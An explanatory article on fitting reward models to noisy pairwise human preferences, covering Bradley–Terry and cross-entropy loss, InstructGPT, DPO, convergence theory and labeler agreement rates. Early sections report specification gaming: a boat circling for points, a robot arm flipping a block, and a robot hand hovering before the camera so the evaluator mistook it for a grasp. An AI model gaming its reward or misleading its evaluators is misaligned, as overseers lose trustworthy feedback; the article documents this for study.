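# Training Reward Models with Cross-Entropy on Noisy Human Preferences

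## Learning a reward from pairwise choices

A reward model is a neural network that gives an item a single numerical score. The item can be anything a person can judge, such as a video clip of a simulated robot or a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers train the network on preference labels, each recording which of two items a person chose (1 for the first, 0 for the second), until chosen items tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual method turns the two scores into a predicted probability of the person's choice, then applies a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, when the network gave the recorded choice a low probability.

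Developers then use the scores as the target for training another system, most often a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT made it famous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the web.

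### Rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent receives over time.

Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater almost at random, and the temperature swings widely. After many rounds it settles on something like "on below 70, off above". Nobody wrote that rule, and the reward determined which of the possible rules the policy learned, so a mistake in the reward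 would make the policy learn the wrong behaviour.

The thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but rewards for most tasks are harder to specify, even for some tasks that a child could judge by watching. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and repeatedly caught fire and rammed other boats. It scored 20% more on average than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases of this kind. In one, a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one, but the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the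 red block over instead of stacking it.

Even experts struggle to write good reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The experts only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of them wrote a reward whose best policy failed at the task.

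One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. These numbers seem to rank the states sensibly by how pleasant they are, but reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Most of the experts (83%) compared the states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

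Reward functions for real applications have the same problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran eight sanity checks on published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws almost everywhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) offer a partial explanation in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer makes sure the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the agent then meets a kind of terrain they never considered.

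Language models now write reward code and revise it automatically, but this has not removed the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on benchmarks that include a simulated humanoid learning to walk and crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but most people would probably agree that hopping backwards or rocking in place isn't walking.

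The same study shows that people judge behavior better than they specify it only when they can see what matters. On simple manipulation tasks with a robot arm, raters' judgments of whether the robot had succeeded tracked the benchmark score closely (a correlation of 0.78). On assistive tasks such as scratching a patient's itch, the correlation fell to 0.36, because success depends on contact force, which a video does not show.

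### Why comparisons and not scores

If people can judge an outcome that they cannot specify, a developer can collect their judgements and fit a reward to them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that brought this approach to modern neural networks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two items instead of scoring each one. Comparisons avoid the need for a scale that stays the same across items and raters, which marks out of ten would require. The researchers say they found it much easier for people to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores, though they report this as experience, without a measurement.

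"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared two reward models trained without human labels. One was fitted to comparisons based on a task's true reward, and the other directly to the true reward totals. On simulated robots the comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals vary so much in size that a network struggles to predict them. On Atari video games neither method won consistently. The case for comparisons is therefore good but not overwhelming. Comparisons also lose information, because a label of 1 or 0 doesn't record whether the person thought the winner was slightly or vastly better.

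The idea of building a scale from comparisons is much older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that every item has a value on a mental scale and that its perceived value varies from one occasion to the next, so the distance between two items can be estimated from how often people pick one over the other. He started with things like weights and handwriting samples and soon moved on to attitudes, for example by having people compare statements about capital punishment. Ernst Zermelo worked out a closely related method for tournament results in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952, and it is now known as the Bradley-Terry model. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice extends the same rule to choices among more than two options.

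In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the first item depends only on the score gap, which is the first item's score minus the second's. A gap of zero gives even odds, and the probability rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve as the gap increases. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

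### A backflip and a bear story

In the clip example, which comes from the same 2017 paper, the researchers wanted a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips but had no reward function for them. At first the policy moves the robot aimlessly. Software shows a person pairs of clips of this motion, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the clip that looks more like a backflip, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is left out of the data. A reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and training fits each clip's total to the person's choices. Meanwhile an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward. As the motion improves, the person compares new clips of it. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

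The reward model makes this feasible, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people could judge. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

It also matters that people keep giving comparisons during training. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start, the reward model sometimes captured only part of Pong. The resulting agent avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on and on. Another hazard is that the reward model learns what looked good to the judge. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which the human evaluator mistook for a grasp.

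The standard example for chatbots is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote example answers to prompts (a prompt is the text that a user types in). The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The trained model can write many such stories, some better than others. The labelers then ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four stories contains six pairwise choices, and the researchers fitted a reward model to such choices. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm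 called PPO to train the language model to score higher on the reward model, using 31,000 further unlabeled prompts.

Here the policy is the language model. A whole answer counts as a single action and earns a single reward, as Lambert explains, whereas the robot receives reward moment by moment. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like the text it was trained on.

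The labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many. Ouyang and colleagues say that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and they do not claim that it captures human values in general.

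A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took N as high as 60,000. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to quantify how far selection moves the answers from the model's normal output. For best-of-N, they compute it as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 6 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000, so each equal increase in divergence requires far more samples than the one before.

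### Checking a reward model

The simplest check is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs kept out of training on which the reward model scores the recorded winner higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy measures agreement with the labels, even when they are wrong, which is a serious weakness if the labels are unreliable. If one held-out label in ten is wrong, a perfect reward model gets 90%, and a model with higher accuracy has matched some of the mistakes. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps, and it covers only items like those in the held-out pairs, while training a policy against the reward model tends to produce items unlike them.

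Estimating the true quality of answers takes many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and later fell, even as the smaller model's own score kept rising. This effect, called overoptimisation, appeared with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

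The labels in that experiment contained no noise, since the answer with the higher gold score always won. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used noiseless labels in some runs and drew the winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities in others. In both cases the achievable gain in gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so past a certain point more optimisation doesn't help without more labels. Raising that limit takes many more labels, because it grows only with the logarithm of their number.

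Gold reward models have made much of the research on label noise possible, but each is a fixed network, so unlike a person it gives the same answer the same score every time. Any inconsistency in the labels comes from noise that the experimenter designed and added.

### The assumption behind the fit

The standard way of fitting a reward model assumes that every choice reflects one stable set of scores, and that choices depart from those scores only by chance, less often as the score gap grows. But two labelers can disagree about which bear story is better because they want different things from a story, and one labeler can choose differently from one day to the next. In early work by Christiano and colleagues, human labels did as well as or slightly worse than labels computed from the game's true reward on most Atari games, and 5,500 human labels often did only about as well as 3,300 computed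 ones. The researchers suspected mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling, but could not tell these causes apart.

A network trained with cross-entropy will learn a set of scores however much the labels contradict one another. This leaves open what the scores represent and whether a different loss, cleaner labels or another way of fitting the reward would bring them closer to what people want.

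## The cross-entropy loss step by step

The cross-entropy loss is based on Thurstone's model of choice, in which a person perceives each item's fixed score with some random error and picks the item that seems better.

### From noisy judgements to a probability

Call the items A and B, their scores r(A) and r(B), and the score gap Δ = r(A) − r(B). The person picks A when B's error minus A's error is less than Δ. The probability of picking A therefore depends only on the gap and the distribution of the errors.

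The Bradley–Terry model follows if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose the person perceives A's value as t. The chance that B seems worse is then exp(−exp(r(B) − t)). Multiplying this by the probability density of t, which is exp(r(A) − t) · exp(−exp(r(A) − t)), and integrating over all values of t gives

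P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), which is the logistic function σ(Δ). For example, when Δ = 2, the probability is 0.881.

If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the same reasoning gives Thurstone's model, in which the probability follows the cumulative normal curve. Once the scores are rescaled by about 1.7, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. They differ more in relative terms when one item is far better. At a score gap of 6, the Bradley–Terry model gives the worse item a 0.25% chance of winning, while the rescaled Thurstone model gives it about 0.02%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the preference for the logistic curve to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

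They also point out that errors can arise even when every labeler is consistent. Each labeler could have fixed biases and always give the same answer, with the randomness coming only from which labeler sees the pair. The probabilities and the formula would be the same for a single labeler who wavers, so training a reward model on one label per pair can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within a person.

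The Bradley–Terry model also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Solving P = σ(Δ) for the gap gives Δ = log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the choice. Suppose A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four. Each gap is then log 3, or about 1.10. Gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is 2 log 3 = log 9, and A should beat C nine times in ten. (Thurstone's model predicts almost the same, 91%.)

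Real choices may not follow this rule. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If people chose A over B, B over C, and A over C three times in four each, the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A would sum to log 3, and no set of scores could reproduce all three frequencies. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit would predict 68% for A over B and for B over C, and 82% for A over C, instead of the observed 75% for each.

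### From the probability to the loss

A developer has the labels and needs to work back to the scores. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent labels is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the task into minimisation. With y = 1 if the person chose the first item and y = 0 if they chose the second, each label contributes

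loss = −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Papers on language models usually write it as −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). Lambert notes that some use the equivalent form log(1 + exp(loser's score − winner's score)).

| Score gap Δ | Predicted probability that the first item wins | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it does not |
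|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.002 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares several variants of this loss, lists the same values for gaps of 1 and 3. The two losses in each row always differ by exactly the gap. When the model is confident, the loss is therefore close to zero if the label agrees with it and roughly equal to the gap if the label contradicts it.

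When labels conflict, the logarithm in cross-entropy makes the model's predictions match the frequency of people's choices, as long as its scores are flexible enough. Suppose people choose A over B three times in four. The average loss is 0.60 at a gap of 0.5, falls to a minimum of 0.56 at a gap of log 3 (about 1.10), and rises to 0.63 at a gap of 2. At the minimum, the model predicts a 75% chance that people choose A. Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the labels, without the logarithm, is a different objective. In this example, that average keeps rising as the gap grows, because raising the probability of A increases the probability of three labels for every one it decreases.

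### How each label moves the scores

Gradient descent trains the network by adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) − y, so each step pushes the gap in proportion to y − σ(Δ), the label minus the predicted probability. At a gap of 2, this difference is 0.119 if the label favors the first item, which pushes the gap up, and −0.881 if it favors the second, which pushes the gap down. The size of the parameter step also depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the parameters affect the two scores.

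At a gap of log 3, three labels for A each push the gap up by 0.25 and one label for B pushes it down by 0.75, so the pushes cancel and the fit settles there. A contradicting label can push by at most 1, however confident the model is. This limits the influence of a single wrong label, but a wrong label on an easy pair still pushes much harder than a correct one.

### What the labels leave undetermined

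The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward model that scores two stories 1 and 3 fits the labels as well as one that scores them 101 and 103. With language models, people normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The labels alone therefore cannot show whether a good bear story deserves a higher score than a good recipe. That comparison depends on how the network happens to generalise from one prompt to another.

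Developers fix the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labelers' own example answers scored 0 on average.

The unit of the scores depends on the assumed amount of noise. If the errors and the true gaps were both twice as large, the choices would look the same. The logistic formula fixes the size of the errors in advance, so a score gap measures how reliably people choose one item over the other, not how much better the item is in any other sense. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that if labelers become less attentive in a way that shrinks every log-odds by the same factor, the fitted scores all shrink by that factor. The ranking stays the same.

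The shrinkage can still affect later training, when developers weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original language model. If the scores shrink by half and the penalty's weight stays the same, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the reward. Developers can avoid this by rescaling the scores or retuning the penalty, but they can't determine the right scale from the labels.

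### Labels that always agree

Suppose every person who compares A with B chooses A. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−Δ)), which keeps falling as the gap Δ grows. The size of its gradient, 1 − σ(Δ), shrinks but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. A single dissenting label makes the best gap finite. If A wins 9 comparisons out of 10, the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2, and if A wins 99 out of 100, it is about 4.6.

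Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous. A network flexible enough to give every item its own score could push all the gaps towards infinity, including the gaps for pairs with wrong labels. It would then fit the training data perfectly and predict every preference with certainty.

In practice, several things prevent this. The same network scores every item, so the scores can't all move independently. Developers also penalize large parameters and stop training early. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its training data. These choices partly determine how large the score gaps become.

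### Learning rewards for moments from labels on clips

In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its moments, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is σ(sum over the first clip − sum over the second). Training on a label therefore raises the reward of every moment in the winning clip and lowers the reward of every moment in the losing one. A single label doesn't identify which moment decided the choice. The network can learn this only from many comparisons, because good moments appear more often in winning clips than in losing ones.

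When a person marked two clips as equally good, the researchers used a label of 0.5. The loss formula stays the same. The push becomes 0.5 − σ(Δ), which moves the two totals towards each other. Ties are therefore informative, and they counteract the tendency of gaps to grow without limit.

The system had further safeguards against overfitting:

- The researchers trained several networks, usually three, each on a random sample of the labels drawn with replacement. They normalised each network's rewards and then averaged them.
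- Each network had a held-out set containing a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the data. The researchers adjusted a penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on this set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If gaps had started to grow merely to fit individual labels, the training loss would have fallen while the held-out loss rose, and the penalty would have increased.
- They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction formula so that it never reaches certainty.

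The system also used disagreement between the networks to help choose which clips to show. It generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and picked the ones on which the networks' predictions varied most. The researchers call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested its system on eight simulated robotics tasks, with the true reward hidden from the agent. With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 labels computed from the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on that reward directly, probably because the learned reward was also positive for behaviour that usually leads to success, which gave the agent earlier guidance.

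Human labels ranged from half as useful as computed ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results come from a single training run per task, and a member of the research team labeled the clips for two of the tasks, so small differences are weak evidence.

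Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels per game, were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on only 3,300 computed labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, agents trained on computed labels improved a lot but never caught up with it. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game's own reward was too hard to find by random exploration.

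Clip length mattered too. In the robotics tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. Longer clips gave more information per label but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

### Scoring whole answers

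For language models, a whole answer gets a single score. Developers typically start from a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, the network takes the prompt and the answer as input, and the new layer computes the score from the network's internal representation at the final token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the same as before, averaged over the pairs.

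Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model this way. They also tried 175 billion parameters, but training at that size could be unstable. Their labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs and the pairs were closely related. They solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt together. This also took less computation, since the network ran only once on each answer.

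Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes some information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this approach with fitting the probability of the whole ranking at once. The estimates from both methods approach the true reward as the data grow, but those from fitting the whole ranking vary less when there are many rankings.

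The architecture also affects the size of each update. In the final layer, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the answer's representation, so the update to those weights is the prediction error multiplied by the difference between the two answers' representations. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of this update equals the prediction error times the distance between the representations. It also shows that the same product, up to a constant factor, is an upper limit on the size of the update to the rest of the network, provided the network changes smoothly.

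Two programs that are identical except for one logical error probably have very similar representations, so the label has little effect even if the reward model prefers the broken program. A polite refusal and a detailed answer to a harmful request look very different, so their label has a large effect. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors and found that the updates still grew steadily with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, a set of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

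Their correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations, measured relative to a running average of that distance. They tested it on two language models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. In all four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Accuracy fell slightly in a few other categories. Best-of-N selection, as scored by a gold reward model, also improved for the one model they tested.

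Large updates for distant pairs affect what reward models learn because the models usually see each pair only once. These updates are not a mistake in the loss itself, since reweighting the pairs would lead to the same scores if the Bradley–Terry model were right, there were enough data, and training ran until the fit was perfect. NormBT's gains suggest that ordinary training neglects subtle differences. The gains may be smaller where people label similar answers least reliably, because NormBT then gives extra weight to the noisiest labels.

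### DPO: the same loss without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same loss to train the language model directly. It starts from the usual RLHF goal of maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is normally the language model before preference training, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it.

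This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward / β).

Solving this for the reward gives

reward = β log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Any policy can therefore serve as a reward model. It implicitly gives a high reward to answers that it has made more likely than they were under the reference model. The extra term would be very hard to compute, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the score gap. What remains is the familiar loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now

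β log(policy / reference) for the winner − β log(policy / reference) for the loser.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every gap is 0 and every loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1, predicting a choice with probability 0.881 requires a gap of 2, so the probability of the winner relative to the loser must rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes per token can produce this factor because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each answer has 200 tokens, the probability of each token needs to rise by only about 5% in the winner and fall by about 5% in the loser.

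The gradient has the same form as before. Each pair's influence is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice, so pairs that the model ranks against the recorded choice have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent every reward function up to a prompt-dependent constant, which the labels can't determine. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and it matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

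DPO skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it also has a problem with unanimous labels. If one answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty can offset the reward model's score gaps if they are moderate. In DPO, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing, and the policy can drift far from the reference model because of a single label. Sun and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues with identifying this kind of overfitting when preferences are deterministic.

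### Why one comparison per pair can be enough

Researchers also use the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots, with far more comparisons per item than in typical reward-model training. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a ranking of 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating separate scores for N items from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A typical reward-model dataset with N answers has only N/2, because each answer appears in a single pair.

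Reward models compute the score from features of the answer, so they can learn from a dataset that compares each pair only once. If each answer had its own free score, every gap would go to infinity, and nothing would connect one pair with another. Suppose 1,000 pairs of stories differ only in that one story in each pair is 100 words longer, and the longer one wins 750 times. Only one number has to be fitted, the value of an extra 100 words, and the best fit is log 3. The 1,000 labels act like repeated measurements of this value, so their errors average out even though no pair was compared twice.

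With several features, this becomes logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features, a method statisticians were using for paired comparisons by 1973. A neural network replaces the hand-picked features with representations learned from text. It can also score an answer that no one has compared, which is impossible when each item has its own separately fitted score.

Averaging works only if the features capture what people care about and the errors are not correlated with the features. If labelers mistakenly favor longer stories, the fitted reward model scores longer stories higher, as if labelers valued length.

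### When the fit converges to the true reward

Zhu and colleagues prove a convergence result for the simplest case. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known, fixed features, as if developers trained only the last layer of a language model. The features and the weights have bounded size, and the weights sum to zero so that an arbitrary constant can't creep in. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With n comparisons, the error of the fitted weights is then, with high probability, at most about

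(1/γ) × √(d/n).

Four times as many labels therefore halve the error. The number γ depends on how large the scores may be. If the bound on a score is 2, γ is about 0.105, but if it is 6, γ is about 0.0025, and the guarantee becomes more than 40 times weaker, because labels give little information about the exact size of a score gap when people almost always make the same choice. The result also bounds the error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. If no pair differs in length, the labels give no information about the value of length.

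Accurate weights in this sense do not guarantee a good policy. For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. This can happen because an answer that appears in very few comparisons may get too high a score by luck. They instead rank answers by a cautious lower estimate of the score, which subtracts more when there is less data. If the comparisons cover the best answers reasonably well, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They see the penalty for drifting from the original language model as a practical version of the same caution.

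Sun and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks but still assume that each answer has a fixed representation of d numbers. The true reward must be a smooth function of that representation, and pairs with nearly certain outcomes must be rare. The network needs a suitable depth, width and sparsity, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. Under these conditions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. The score gaps also approach the true gaps across most of the representation space, so the network recovers the reward up to a constant.

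The theorem's error bound shrinks too slowly to give much reassurance about any real dataset. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks as n raised to the power −(1 + α)b / ((1 + α)b + d), where b measures the smoothness of the reward and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare the nearly certain pairs are. With α = 1, b = 2 and a representation of d = 2,048 numbers, halving the bound would take about 2⁵¹³ times as many labels. Reward models clearly learn much faster than this, perhaps because, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, the representations of meaningful text occupy only a small part of the available space.

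According to the theory, the error in a score gap grows as the outcome becomes more certain, so Sun and colleagues recommend labeling pairs of items whose rewards are relatively close. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, people contradict themselves and each other most on these pairs.

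## How consistent human choices are

Researchers can measure the consistency of preference labels by asking two people about the same pair, asking one person about the same pair twice, or checking whether one person's choices across several pairs fit a single ranking. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. Two people with firm but opposite tastes would each give the same answers when asked again, but would never agree with each other. Someone who always picked the longer answer would produce a coherent ranking, but it would be based on length rather than quality.

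### Agreement between people

Two people who compare the same two answers from a language model typically pick the same one 60% to 75% of the time. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

The most detailed figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries. Its hired labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and its researchers 73%. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model, to about 80% on the easiest, which were between a machine's summary and a human's. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many of the disagreements were therefore not firm differences of taste, although one person may also just give way to the other in a discussion.

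Figures for chatbot answers vary more. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a widely used dataset. About 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of its comparisons, and Anthropic did not screen the workers for agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev gave 720 pairs from this dataset to 33 people on a graduate computer science course, with two people judging each pair. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement rates for crowdworkers who judged answers on helpfulness and safety, and *Aya Model* (2024) reports a second round of human ratings for a multilingual chatbot.

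| Labels | People compared | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labelers with each other | 73% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| *Aya Model* | Two rounds of ratings on 100 prompts, in five languages | 67% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% |
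| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers giving one overall preference | 62% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two people per pair, 720 pairs | 59% |

Disagreement at this level can change the result of an evaluation. In the French part of the Aya test, the new model beat its rival on 72% of prompts in one round of ratings and on 58% in the other.

Some papers report Cohen's kappa instead of percentage agreement. Kappa is the agreement in excess of chance, divided by the largest possible excess, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common choices, 70% agreement gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, such as when one person calls A much better and the other calls B much better.

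The highest published kappas come from filtered data. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people compared each pair of responses, rating one as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. The weighted kappa of their raw answers was 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three closest answers for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even these were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used much the same procedure on 40,476 pairs with more than 6,400 annotators, and report 0.890. But keeping the three closest answers out of five would raise kappa even if everyone answered at random, so the raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how consistently people judged.

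Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev let people say they had no preference, and their 59% agreement rate counts a tie against a choice as a disagreement. If such cases count as compatible, the rate rises to 81%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs, and the researchers left out one who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Many datasets don't allow ties, so a labeler who sees no difference between two answers must still pick one, and the resulting label is close to random.

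A vague question lowers agreement too. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed 61.65% of the time on an overall preference, but 69.00% on which answer was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer. Some of them presumably agreed about both qualities but weighed them differently. Still, most of the disagreement remained when they judged the two qualities separately.

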